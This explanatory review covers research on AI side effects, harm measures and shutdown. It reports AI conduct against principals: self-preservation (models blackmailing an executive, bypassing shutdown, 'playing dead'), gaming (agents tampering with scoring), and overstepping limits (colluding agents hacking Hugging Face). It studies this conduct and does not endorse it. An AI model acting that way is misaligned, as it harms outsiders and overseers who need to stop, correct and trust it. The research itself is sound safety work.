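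Before adding an action to its plan, the agent checks whether any effect would break a "don't disturb" rule. Suppose it is told to free up space, and one rule forbids losing files that have no backup. Before deleting such a file, the agent can back it up, or it can look for another way to free the space. If no permitted plan exists, it must refuse the order. Weld and Etzioni rank "don't disturb" rules above the user's goal and "restore" rules, which tell the agent to clean up after itself, below it. An agent that can't clean up may therefore still finish its task.

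If "the person is standing" is a "don't disturb" condition, the delivery robot takes the detour no matter how much reward the shortcut would bring. If it is a "restore" condition, the robot may knock the person down as long as it helps them up before it finishes. If the robot has no arms, its planner fails to add this step and the robot leaves the person on the ground.

Rules measured from the initial world never contradict each other, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. But they protect only what is intact at the start. If a person is already hurt when the robot sets off, the condition "the person is unhurt" is false in W₀, and the robot can injure them further without breaking the rule. To prevent this, the designer would need a condition that includes degrees of injury.

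Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent knows everything about the initial world, can predict its actions' effects exactly, and is the only cause of change. None of these assumptions holds for a robot in a street, and Weld and Etzioni call weakening them the most important open problem. They also consider agents that prevent people from hurting themselves, as Asimov's law requires, but expect users to find this extremely annoying. Such an agent might spend all its time looking for dangers and never do any useful work.

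### Penalties for side effects

A designer cannot list everything that a robot should leave alone. Later researchers therefore tried to penalise side effects in general, meaning changes that an agent makes to its surroundings although its task does not require them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent

reward − β × (deviation of the current state from a baseline state),

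where β sets the weight of the penalty. Unlike a ban, a penalty lets the agent break eggs when someone has asked for an omelette, if the reward for the omelette is large enough. The same agent would still walk round a vase, because breaking it saves only a little time.

The researchers, all at the AI company DeepMind, compared three baselines.

| Baseline | What the agent compares the present with | Unwanted incentive |
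|---|---|---|
| **Starting state** | The world when the agent began | To stop other people from changing things |
| **Inaction** | The world if the agent had never acted | To undo its own good work |
| **Stepwise inaction** | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | To ignore harm that skipping the action would also have caused |

The researchers tested the baselines in gridworlds, simple simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. They scored behaviour from 0, for the unwanted behaviour, to 1, for the best possible. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting state as the baseline, two of the three penalties they tested lowered the score to 0, because the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop the person from eating it.

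In another world, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken under the inaction baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. With several of the penalties, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. By the same logic, a robot rewarded for pulling someone out of the road would have a reason to push them back.

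Stepwise inaction avoided both problems, although the researchers also had to compare future states so that the agent would count delayed damage from its actions. This baseline fails in their example of a car on a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing would lead to a crash that spills the coffee in the car, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling it. The baseline should be "keep following the road", but it is hard to define such a baseline for every task.

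### If the person recovers

The size of the penalty also depends on how the designer measures deviation. The simplest measure uses R(x; y), the reachability of the baseline state y from the agent's current state x. R is 1 if the agent is already in y and shrinks as the number of steps needed to get there increases. The penalty is 1 − R.

For the delivery robot, the baseline is a world in which the person is standing and unhurt. If the person never recovers, the robot cannot reach that state and the deviation is 1. The detour lowers the robot's reward by 2, so it takes the detour if β is greater than 2. If the person instead gets up unhurt after ten minutes, each step takes a minute, and reachability shrinks by 1 per cent per step, the deviation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096. The robot then takes the detour only if β is greater than about 21. With β set at 10, it would avoid permanently injuring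 someone but would knock down anyone who could get up unhurt within ten minutes.

A reversibility penalty measures how far the world is from the baseline and how hard it is to get back, so it is a poor measure of pain. Ten minutes of agony could count the same as a chair that someone has to put back in its place. If the measure of reachability ignores how long the return takes, the penalty for a temporary injury is zero.

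Krakovna and colleagues prefer relative reachability, which averages the loss of reachability over all states. Unlike the simpler measure, it distinguishes breaking one vase from breaking a hundred. In a world where the agent had to push a box out of its way, only the simpler measure led it to push the box into a corner from which it could not be retrieved.

But relative reachability gives every state the same weight, regardless of how much it matters. Suppose the robot's description of the world contains one vase, either whole or broken, and one person, either well or permanently hurt. Breaking the vase puts half of all states out of reach, and so does permanently hurting the person, so both actions get a penalty of 0.5β. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps with the help of human feedback, but the designer would then be supplying much of the information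 that the penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, generalise the idea from reaching states to achieving goals. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals, and the agent pays for any change in how well it could achieve them. In one version, the penalty for an action a is

λ × Σ|Q_i(a) − Q_i(a₀)| / ΣQ_i(a₀),

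where a₀ is the baseline action, such as doing nothing, Q_i(a) is the most the agent could still achieve on goal i after taking action a, and λ sets the weight.

Suppose the robot has two auxiliary goals, reaching the charger and handing something to the person in the passage, and each is worth 10 if the robot does nothing. Knocking the person down leaves the first value unchanged and reduces the second to 4, so the penalty is λ × 6/20, or 0.3λ. If the detour changes neither value, the robot takes it once λ exceeds about 6.7. If the charger were the only auxiliary goal, the penalty for knocking the person down would be zero. Like the ability to return, this measure concerns the agent's own options, so it protects a person only where hurting them would limit those options.

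Even so, random auxiliary goals work surprisingly well. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that agents in gridworlds behaved cautiously and still did their tasks when their auxiliary goals were random and carried no information about what the designer wanted. This is plausibly because random goals depend on many features of a small world, so breaking almost anything affects some of them.

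These experiments are small and several years old. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing. They calculated reachability between every pair of states, which for 10,000 states means 100 million pairs. They also chose the β that scored best on the designer's true preferences, a score that designers outside a gridworld do not have.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the goals with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the weight λ while the agent runs, which gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This is more useful than a fixed, guessed λ, but it still permits some harm. If the target were 1 per cent and the undesirable outcome were knocking someone down, a robot could knock down about 100 people in 10,000 deliveries.

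### Harm compared with what would otherwise have happened

Philosophers often hold that an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a quantity that an agent can calculate. When chance plays no part, it comes to

harm = max(0, U(default) − U(actual)),

where U(actual) is how well off the person is after the agent's action, and U(default) is how well off they would have been if the agent had taken some default action instead. If the outcome is uncertain, the agent averages over what might have happened.

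Suppose the person's utility U is 0 when standing and −5 when knocked down, and the robot's default is to wait outside the passage. The shortcut then causes a harm of 0 − (−5) = 5, and the detour causes none. An agent that subtracts λ times the harm values the shortcut at 10 − 5λ and the detour at 8, so it takes the detour when λ exceeds 0.4. The method can count the harm even if the person recovers, because U can include ten minutes of pain.

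The designer could instead add people's utility directly to the robot's reward, but then a benefit to one person can offset an injury to another. Suppose the shortcut gets medicine to a patient sooner, which is worth 6 to the patient. In the sum, this gain outweighs the 5 that the person in the passage loses. If we apply the harm formula to each person separately, the patient's gain counts as zero harm rather than negative harm, so it cannot offset the injury. The agent's reward can still include the benefit of the medicine, but a λ above 1 gives an injury more weight than an equal benefit.

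A simple comparison misses the harm if somebody else would have caused the same injury. Suppose a second robot is close behind and would have knocked the person down a moment later. The person would have fallen either way, so the formula gives zero harm for the first robot. If both robots use the formula, each can count zero harm because the other would have caused the fall.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, avoid this by asking what actually caused the outcome. Causal analysis lets us hold some facts fixed while we imagine a different action. The second robot did not hit anyone, so we can hold that fixed and ask what would have happened if the first robot had waited. The person would have stayed on their feet, so the first robot caused the fall.

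Beckers and his co-authors also use a default utility d, which is a level of well-being, whereas Richens and colleagues use a default action. In simple cases, an action does harm if it leaves the person below d and some other action would have left them better off. This definition classifies an action as harmful or not, while the formula gives an amount of harm that the agent can trade against its reward.

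### Boundaries

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, proposed another approach in a 2022 series of essays. He suggested that living systems, from cells to people and countries, have boundaries that others should respect, such as a cell's membrane or a person's skin. An agent would be safe if it left these boundaries intact, and it would not need to know what each person wants.

Critch formalises a boundary as an approximate Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates a system's inside from its outside. If you know the state of the blanket, also knowing the state of the outside doesn't help you predict what will happen inside. He divides the blanket into a passive part, through which the outside affects the inside, and an active part, through which the inside affects the outside. Any influence that bypasses the blanket is a leak, which can be measured using information theory.

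Even with a boundary and a leak defined this way, a robot still needs a method for finding a person's boundary from camera images and choosing actions that respect it. The delivery robot example also shows that a leak is not the same as an injury, since a shove and a handshake both reach the person through their skin. To distinguish them, the definition would also have to include something such as whether the person agreed to the contact or can still control their own body.

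### When people respond to the agent

In the calculations so far, the person has only stood in the passage. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, argue that an AI system's effects depend on how people respond to it, so a safety analysis should treat the person and the system as a single feedback loop. They define safety as meeting a person's critical needs at all times. These needs are limits the system must never break, while the person's other values belong in the objective it tries to maximise.

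The state in their model includes the outside world, the person's beliefs and intentions, and the AI's internal picture of the situation. The designer sets a bound on what the person might do, and the analysis looks for the AI policy that does best against the worst behaviour within that bound:

V = max (over AI policies) min (over human behaviour) min (over time) ℓ,

where ℓ is the safety margin, which is negative when a critical need has gone unmet. The AI can keep the person safe if V is zero or more.

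Suppose that on the shortcut the delivery robot would pass 60 centimetres from the person if they stepped aside, pass 20 centimetres away if they stood still, and hit them if they stepped forward. If the bound includes stepping forward, V is negative for the shortcut and the robot takes the detour. If the designer excludes stepping forward as unreasonable, the worst case is 20 centimetres and the robot takes the shortcut.

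An agent that only maximised V would be too cautious to be useful, so Bajcsy and Fisac adapt the safety filter from control theory. For each action the AI proposes, a monitor predicts whether a fallback policy could still keep the person safe afterwards. The filter replaces the action only if the answer is no. They prove that this keeps the person safe if the AI starts in a safe state, the monitor's predictions are accurate, and the person stays within the assumed bound.

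Bajcsy and Fisac's main example is a chatbot that helps a child prepare food. Telling the child to take a bowl is harmless, but the child may then put a metal bowl in the microwave. A chatbot with a safety filter would specify a microwave-safe bowl at the start. They tested whether a language model could recognise such hazards by giving GPT-4 a similar conversation about popcorn, and its reply included a warning that the bowl might not be suitable. They describe this as anecdotal evidence. The paper is a plan for research, and at the time engineers had built safety filters only for physical machines such as robots and aircraft.

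The filter also protects people only from harm that the AI can recognise. Bajcsy and Fisac's guarantee covers the states in which the AI judges that a critical need may have gone unmet, which can differ from the states in which one really has. For example, a chatbot that insults someone may not notice the effect on them. Because the AI learns its model of people from data, Bajcsy and Fisac expect that only statistical assurances will be possible for the foreseeable future.

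### Who sets the baseline and the price

All these methods compare what an agent does with a baseline, and people can reasonably disagree about what that baseline should be. Suppose the delivery robot passes someone who has already fallen and whom it could have helped up. Passing does no harm if the default action is to drive on, but it does a harm of 5 if the default is to help. The definition by Beckers and his co-authors gives the same two results, depending on whether d is the utility of a person lying down or standing up. Choosing between them requires deciding whether a robot has a duty to help strangers, which cannot be settled by mathematics.

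This is a good reason to state the baseline openly, but not to leave harm out. Omitting the penalty in effect sets λ to zero, which is also a choice about how much other people matter. Many cases are also undisputed. For example, the person in the passage would have been standing whether the robot's default is to wait, take the detour or stay at home.

It is harder to measure harm. In the example, the robot takes the detour if λ times the harm is greater than 2, so only the product matters. A company could advertise a λ of 1 and still let its robots use the shortcut by rating a fall at 1.5 instead of 5. Anyone who wants to check how much the robot cares about pedestrians has to see both numbers. (Safety engineers also disagree about whether to count distress and other injuries that nobody can see.)

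The robot also needs an estimate of how likely the harm is. If the shortcut knocks someone down one time in ten, the expected harm is 0.5, and λ has to exceed 4 before the robot takes the detour. If its cameras miss half the people in the passage, it may estimate the risk at one in twenty, and then a λ of 7 would not keep it out.

A strict ban on harm would rule out almost every useful action, because almost all of them carry some risk. Suppose even the detour has one chance in a thousand of knocking someone down, which makes its expected harm 0.005. An agent under the ban would never leave its charger, while an agent with a penalty would stay there only if λ were above 1,600. Bajcsy and Fisac similarly remark that if avoiding failures were enough, people could simply leave the AI switched off.

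A ban can still make sense for grave harm if it applies to the level of risk. For example, a designer could forbid any route on which the chance of a serious injury is above one in ten million, and assign penalties to lesser harms such as a bump or a fright. The robot could then still drive down a street, but it could not exceed the limit on serious injury to make a faster delivery.

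## Agents that act to keep themselves running

Weld and Etzioni took their title from the first of three laws in Isaac Asimov's 1942 story *Runaround*. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either of the other laws, so self-preservation ranks below both avoiding harm to people and obeying them.

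In Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround", a robot weighs the Second Law, to obey orders, against the Third, to protect itself, instead of always putting the order first. Speedy, an expensive robot on Mercury, has an unusually strong Third Law. One of the two men there casually orders it to fetch selenium from a pool that turns out to be dangerous for robots. Speedy circles the pool at the distance where the order and the danger balance. The motion is stable, but the men will die without the selenium. One of them finally walks out into the heat, and Speedy comes to save him because the First Law, to protect humans, overrides the other two. The laws protect people only while they are strictly ranked. If a designer makes the robot weigh them against each other instead, a strong enough interest in its own survival can outweigh an order, and perhaps a person's safety too.

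### Why most goals give an agent a reason to stay on

Asimov's engineers had to build self-protection into their robots, but the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that it would appear without anyone building it in. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he says that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted".

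Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, uses a chess robot to explain why an agent would act to keep itself running. He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. If such a system can examine and improve itself, it will remove inconsistencies in its preferences, because they waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis would drive in circles and never be better off. By a theorem from economics, an agent without such inconsistencies acts as if it maximises the expected value of a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. A chess robot that is switched off plays no chess, so outcomes in which it is off score very low, and the robot will act to prevent them.

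The same steps apply to goals other than chess. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Philosophers call the general claim instrumental convergence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines it as the claim that certain goals are useful for achieving a very wide range of further goals. Omohundro's other examples of such goals include acquiring resources, and he warns that an agent has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

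The strength of an agent's reason to resist shutdown depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose a delivery robot's utility is 10 if its parcel arrives and 0 otherwise, and the parcel has a 95 per cent chance of arriving if the robot stays on. If nobody else would deliver the parcel, shutdown lowers the robot's expected utility by 9.5. If a second robot would take over with a 90 per cent chance of success, shutdown lowers it by only 0.5. A penalty of 1 for blocking the off switch would therefore stop the robot from resisting in the second case but not in the first. Once the parcel has arrived, shutdown no longer affects the robot's utility, so it has no reason to resist.

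A 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, summarised in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), makes the claim more precise. They define a state's power as its average value across many possible reward functions, and prove that the best policies for random reward functions tend to lead to high-power states. For example, suppose switching off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among three others. If all four outcomes have random values, the best one requires staying on three times out of four.

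### Replies to Omohundro

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) writes that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble with the logic, and complains that very smart people still dispute it. Most of the serious disputes are about the argument's assumptions.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes two claims that the argument conflates: that survival would help an agent achieve its goals, and that the agent will pursue survival. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An agent may similarly have other goals, including respect for what people want, that can outweigh its reason to keep running.

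Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that arguments about human extinction depend on a much stronger claim, that agents would resist shutdown even when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe would ruin many goals, so an agent with such goals would have a reason to accept shutdown. The paper also discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about agents that meet certain conditions of rationality. According to the theorem, such an agent prevents its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what happens when the button is left alone, and presses the button itself if it prefers what happens after a press.

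Another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, doubts even the modest bias towards survival, and would not give better than even odds that an agent's choices promote its survival. *The Veto Variable* (2026) answers that we can see the incentive without statistics over possible goals, because stopping an agent early makes it less likely to achieve a goal that takes time. But the paper concedes that we cannot make a prediction from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size.

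Some goals favour shutdown. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the hypothetical example of two AI systems with the same goal, where the weaker one destroys itself to let the stronger one pursue it alone. In that case, the usual argument for self-preservation supports self-destruction, because it treats survival only as a means to the goal.

Omohundro and his critics disagree less than they appear to, since his drives are tendencies that a designer can counteract, and the other values Thorstad describes would counteract them. They disagree about how reliably agents will have those values. Thorstad takes some comfort from a conversation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused to consider giving people tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure. This is weak evidence, because a model that gives the right answer in conversation may act differently when it has tools and a task.

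### Homeostasis and vulnerability

Some researchers think the trouble lies in maximising, and that an agent should instead regulate itself as living bodies do. A body needs enough water and warmth but suffers from too much of either, and it keeps both within bounds, a process called homeostasis. Roland Pihlakas, an AI safety researcher, has proposed agents that keep several such quantities near their targets. A simple score for an agent of this kind is

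−Σ(xᵢ − tᵢ)²,

where xᵢ is the current level of quantity i and tᵢ is its target. When every quantity is on target, the agent gains nothing by acquiring more. It also cannot easily neglect one quantity for the sake of others. A deviation of 4 costs 16 points, while correcting four separate deviations of 1 gains only 4.

This removes much of the reason to collect resources without limit, but not necessarily the reason to stay on. If a flat battery counts as a deviation, being switched off may count as one too. The score also leaves out other people's condition unless the designer includes it among the quantities. Pihlakas and colleagues have built simple simulated worlds to test such agents. In their 2025 study *BioBlue*, they asked language models to keep quantities near their targets over many steps. The models often managed this at first, but later drifted into maximising a single quantity.

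In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio propose building robots from soft, sensor-filled materials that can be damaged and can register the damage. Such a robot would have something at stake in what it does, which Man and Damasio regard as a basis for feelings. In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, build on this idea by arguing that a machine that can read people's emotions but cannot itself be hurt would resemble a sociopath, and that artificial vulnerability could be a foundation for real empathy.

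Omohundro also compares his chess robot to a sociopath, but for the opposite reason: it protects itself at everyone else's expense. A vulnerable robot has more to protect than an invulnerable one, so vulnerability alone could make a robot more dangerous. The proposal therefore depends on linking the robot's condition to other people's.

In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Yoshida and Man tested whether agents help each other when their well-being is linked. They trained pairs of simulated agents that each had to maintain their own well-being. In one version, an agent could observe its partner's internal state. In another, the partner's distress also lowered the agent's own well-being. The agents helped each other only in the second version, so being vulnerable themselves and knowing their partner's condition were not enough to make them help.

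The strength of the link then matters as much as the weight on a penalty for harm. Suppose giving away some energy lowers a robot's well-being by 1 unit and its partner's distress by 3 units. If the robot's well-being also falls by a fraction k of its partner's distress, it helps only when k is greater than one third. In the experiment, the agents could read their partners' internal states directly. A real robot would have to estimate a person's distress from their face, voice or movements, and could miss it entirely.

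### Empowerment for the robot and the human

Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani offer a replacement for Asimov's laws that requires no feelings. In *Empowerment as Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017), they use empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can influence its own future. Formally, it is

max I(A; S′),

where A is the agent's sequence of actions, S′ is what it senses afterwards, and I is the information, in bits, that one gives about the other. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If actions have certain outcomes, empowerment is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. A robot that can reach eight places has an empowerment of 3 bits. If it is switched off, only one outcome is possible, so its empowerment is zero.

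A robot that maximises its own empowerment protects itself, as Asimov's Third Law requires. Salge and Polani also consider the human's empowerment, which the robot should preserve, and the human's influence over the robot, which roughly corresponds to obedience.

Suppose a robot could raise its own empowerment from 2 to 3 bits by parking in a doorway, but this would reduce the number of places a person in the room can reach from eight to two, a loss of 2 bits for the person. The robot keeps the doorway clear if both count equally, but parks there if its own empowerment counts three times as much. The robot takes the person into account because its objective includes a term for the person's empowerment, and someone has to choose how much that term counts.

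A robot can increase a person's empowerment without knowing what the person wants. But more options are not always good for people. Giving a toddler the car keys, for example, increases what the toddler can do but is dangerous. Like penalties based on reversibility, the measure can also miss brief pain, which may leave someone's options unchanged. The tests so far are mostly small simulations. One, by Christian Guckelsberger, Salge and Simon Colton (2016), produced a computer-game companion that supported the player without specific instructions to do so. In *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), Claire Yang, Maya Cakmak and Max Kleiman-Weiner found that an assistant which maximised one simulated person's empowerment could greatly reduce another's, so bystanders can still be harmed unless the calculation includes them.

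### Making shutdown the stable end state

All these designs make the agent's continued operation valuable in some way. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, reverse the idea, so that shutdown is the condition an agent should reach and stay in. (This is Evan Ryan Gunter, not the Gunter who tested cruise control.)

The framework models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process with a set of safe states that the agent cannot leave once it enters them. The designer chooses this set and can restrict it to harmless shutdowns. That would exclude a shutdown in which a humanoid robot falls on someone, if the model describes the fall. An agent penalised at every step until it is off would go straight to shutdown and do no useful work. The framework also covers agents that work for a while before shutting down.

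They ask whether an agent that shuts down in testing will still do so in slightly different surroundings. For agents that earn close to the maximum possible reward, they call a decision process (N, ε)-safe if every policy within ε of the best reaches shutdown in at most N steps on average. To compare surroundings, they also need a measure of distance between processes. Roughly, two states are close if each action brings similar rewards in both and leads to states that are also close.

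According to their theorem, every (N, ε)-safe process has a distance δ within which other processes are (N + 1, ε/2)-safe. Suppose every nearly optimal agent shuts down within 20 steps on average during tests. After a small enough change to the process, agents that meet a stricter standard of optimality will still shut down within 21 steps on average. But the theorem applies only if no state outside the safe set is within √δ of that set.

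Without that condition, the agent may be "playing dead". The counterexample changes the original process so that every route to shutdown leads instead to a state that looks almost identical to shutdown. The agent is inactive in that state, but at each step it has a tiny probability of returning to work. The changed process can be as close to the original as we like, yet no nearly optimal agent ever shuts down in it.

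If a still agent has a one in a thousand chance of waking at each step, an inspector who watches for 100 steps has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing it stay still throughout. Over 10,000 steps, it will almost certainly wake. A technician with a hand inside the machine needs to know whether the agent has stopped for good or could wake again. Something similar happened in experiments with digital organisms, which are self-copying programs that evolve. A researcher tried to remove the fast-copying ones by testing them separately, and the population evolved not to copy itself during the test.

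For language models, the researchers use a different theorem, because a model's behaviour may not be close to optimal for any reward. They treat the model as a fixed function from inputs to probabilities of outputs, and bound how fast the probability of eventual shutdown can fall as its surroundings change. The bound is

(1/(1 − λ)) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × (number of safe states),

where λ is close to 1 if the agent tends to take a long time to shut down. With one safe state and λ = 0.9, the bound is 110. With λ = 0.99, it is 10,100. An agent that takes its time is therefore much harder to vouch for after even a small change.

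Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted change may be too small to be useful, and that an agent can resist shutdown for a while and still satisfy the definition, as long as it eventually stops. Adding a one-in-a-thousand chance of shutdown to every step would make any agent stop within 1,000 steps on average, but the agent could injure many people before then.

### Tests of self-preservation in language models

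For years this debate had little evidence from working systems, as *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, provided some. They gave 16 language models from several companies access to a fictional firm's email. In the best-known scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Many models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

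Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, gives 96 per cent as the highest rate of blackmail. VentureBeat reports rates of 65 to 96 per cent for leading models, and *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) gives 79 to 96 per cent. These ranges cover the models that blackmailed most often. In an adapted version of the scenario, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini blackmailed in only 9 and 1 per cent of runs, respectively.

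The scenario can combine two motives, avoiding shutdown and achieving the assigned goal, because a model that is shut down also fails at its goal. Lynch and colleagues therefore varied them separately. In some versions, the company's plans conflicted with the model's goal but nobody threatened to replace it. In others, the model faced replacement by a successor with the same goal. Either condition alone could produce harmful behaviour. As a control, they removed both the conflict and the threat from a related scenario about leaking company documents, and no model leaked anything.

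The result with a successor that shared the model's goal is the best evidence here that models act to preserve themselves and not only their goals, since the goal would have survived the shutdown. But the setting was highly artificial. The researchers acknowledged that they had left the models few options besides failure and harm, and had placed the compromising information conspicuously close to the threat. A model trained on fiction might have been continuing the story. In a further test, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in about 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test. This suggests that the artificial setting may even have lowered some of the rates, although a model's remarks about its situation do not reliably show how it made its choice.

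*I must delete the evidence* (2026) builds on this design and reports agents that explicitly cover up fraud and violent crime. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reuses the blackmail test to study models after training that rewarded misbehaviour. Another language model judges the answers, and it counts an answer as blackmail only if the tested model actually tries to use personal information as leverage. It does not count merely considering a threat, or telling the executive's boss about the affair to get him fired, so a model can score low on the test and still act in ways that hurt someone.

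Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler experiment without blackmail. They asked 13 models to solve a series of mathematics problems, and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown and carried on in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. The table shows what happened when the researchers told them to comply.

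| Instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Allow the shutdown** | 0% resisted | 2% resisted | 72% resisted |
| **Allow it even if it interrupts the task** | — | — | 67% resisted |
| **Give it priority over every other instruction** | — | — | 2% resisted |

Thorstad sees this as evidence that most models do not resist a clear request. He also cites a follow-up in which Google DeepMind researchers told three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and they stopped resisting. The resistance also disappeared when the researchers explained that a more capable system would replace the models. These results are hard to reconcile with a general drive to survive, and suggest that the models were mostly trying to finish the problems they had been given.

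Omohundro predicted that agents would resist shutdown in order to achieve their goals, whether or not they valued survival for its own sake. An agent that ignores the off switch to finish its task fits that prediction, and it is no less dangerous to someone who needs it to stop. These experiments give his argument some support, at least for certain models and when instructions are unclear. They don't show how often agents would resist shutdown in ordinary use, or when much more is at stake.

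### The Hugging Face incident

An agent can also harm outsiders when nobody is threatening to switch it off. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to examine the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

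Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They looked for ways to pass anyway, and wrongly assumed that the scoring software would check how they had reached their answers. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that the most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Others were looking for solutions to their tasks or for shared infrastructure and login details.

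Some agents ended their own runs, giving up their chance to pass, to gather information for the others. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes one that tried to delay before agreeing to an experiment that would make it fail. Ending one's own run is the opposite of self-preservation, but it resembles the case of the weaker AI system that destroys itself to help one with the same goal. The search for login details fits Omohundro's prediction that agents will acquire resources, so the incident supports that part of his argument but not the part about survival.

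The evidence about the agents' motives comes from their written reasoning, which may be an incomplete account. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI to read them. The model they used most, GPT-5.6 Sol, was involved in the incident, and they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. Their inquiry also covered only one week.

Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* argues that this and similar incidents answer critics who dismissed tests of misbehaviour as too contrived. The incidents show that agents can attack real organisations without being told to, although many of the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking. But they don't confirm that the blackmail scenarios measure a drive to survive. Training an agent to accept shutdown might have made the attack easier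 to stop, but would not have removed the reason for it. An agent that ends its own run also reaches the safe state in a model like that of Gunter and colleagues, even if it has already harmed others.

### A stability budget for agents in control systems

When an AI agent supervises physical equipment, engineers also want to know whether its decisions will upset the machinery. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, consider an agent that can adjust a controller, swap it for another, call on outside software, rearrange the parts of the control system and revise its goals. Each ability may be harmless alone, but together they can make the system unstable. The researchers therefore give all of them a common limit, the stability budget:

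γ > L_θρ + L_dη + βτ̄ + (ln ν_σ)/τ_σ + (ln ν_c)/τ_c.

Here γ is the rate at which the system would settle if the agent changed nothing. Each term on the right uses up part of γ. The table uses invented values for a system with γ = 1 per second.

| Term | What uses up the margin | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **L_θρ** | Adjusting the controller's settings | 0.20 |
| **L_dη** | Revising goals and other design choices | 0.10 |
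| **βτ̄** | Delays from sensing, reasoning and outside software | 0.20 |
| **(ln ν_σ)/τ_σ** | Switching controllers every 2 seconds, with ν_σ = 1.5 | 0.20 |
| **(ln ν_c)/τ_c** | Rearranging the system every 10 seconds, with ν_c = 2 | 0.07 |

The total is 0.77, so the system is stable. If the agent switches controllers every 0.8 seconds instead, that term rises to 0.51 and the total to about 1.08, so stability is no longer guaranteed. The system might still be stable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In one of Eslami and Yu's simulations, without delay or adaptation, the theory required an average of 1.3 seconds between switches, but the system remained stable down to about 1.2.

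When the budget holds, the physical system, the agent's memory, its settings and its continuously changing design choices converge to a chosen resting point. The budget therefore measures the agent's own stability. It limits how fast the agent may revise its goals, but doesn't measure whether the resting point is good for anyone else. A car whose cruise control meets the budget could still hit a pedestrian. Eslami and Yu mention that designers can add barrier functions, but these are a separate requirement.

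The analysis also covers only one agent and assumes it never misunderstands an instruction. Eslami and Yu point out that if different agents control the terms of the budget, none of them can generally check it alone. Even for a single language model, an engineer may struggle to find values for L_θ or L_d. These describe how strongly the model's changes can disturb the machinery, and nobody has an equation for how the model will choose those changes.
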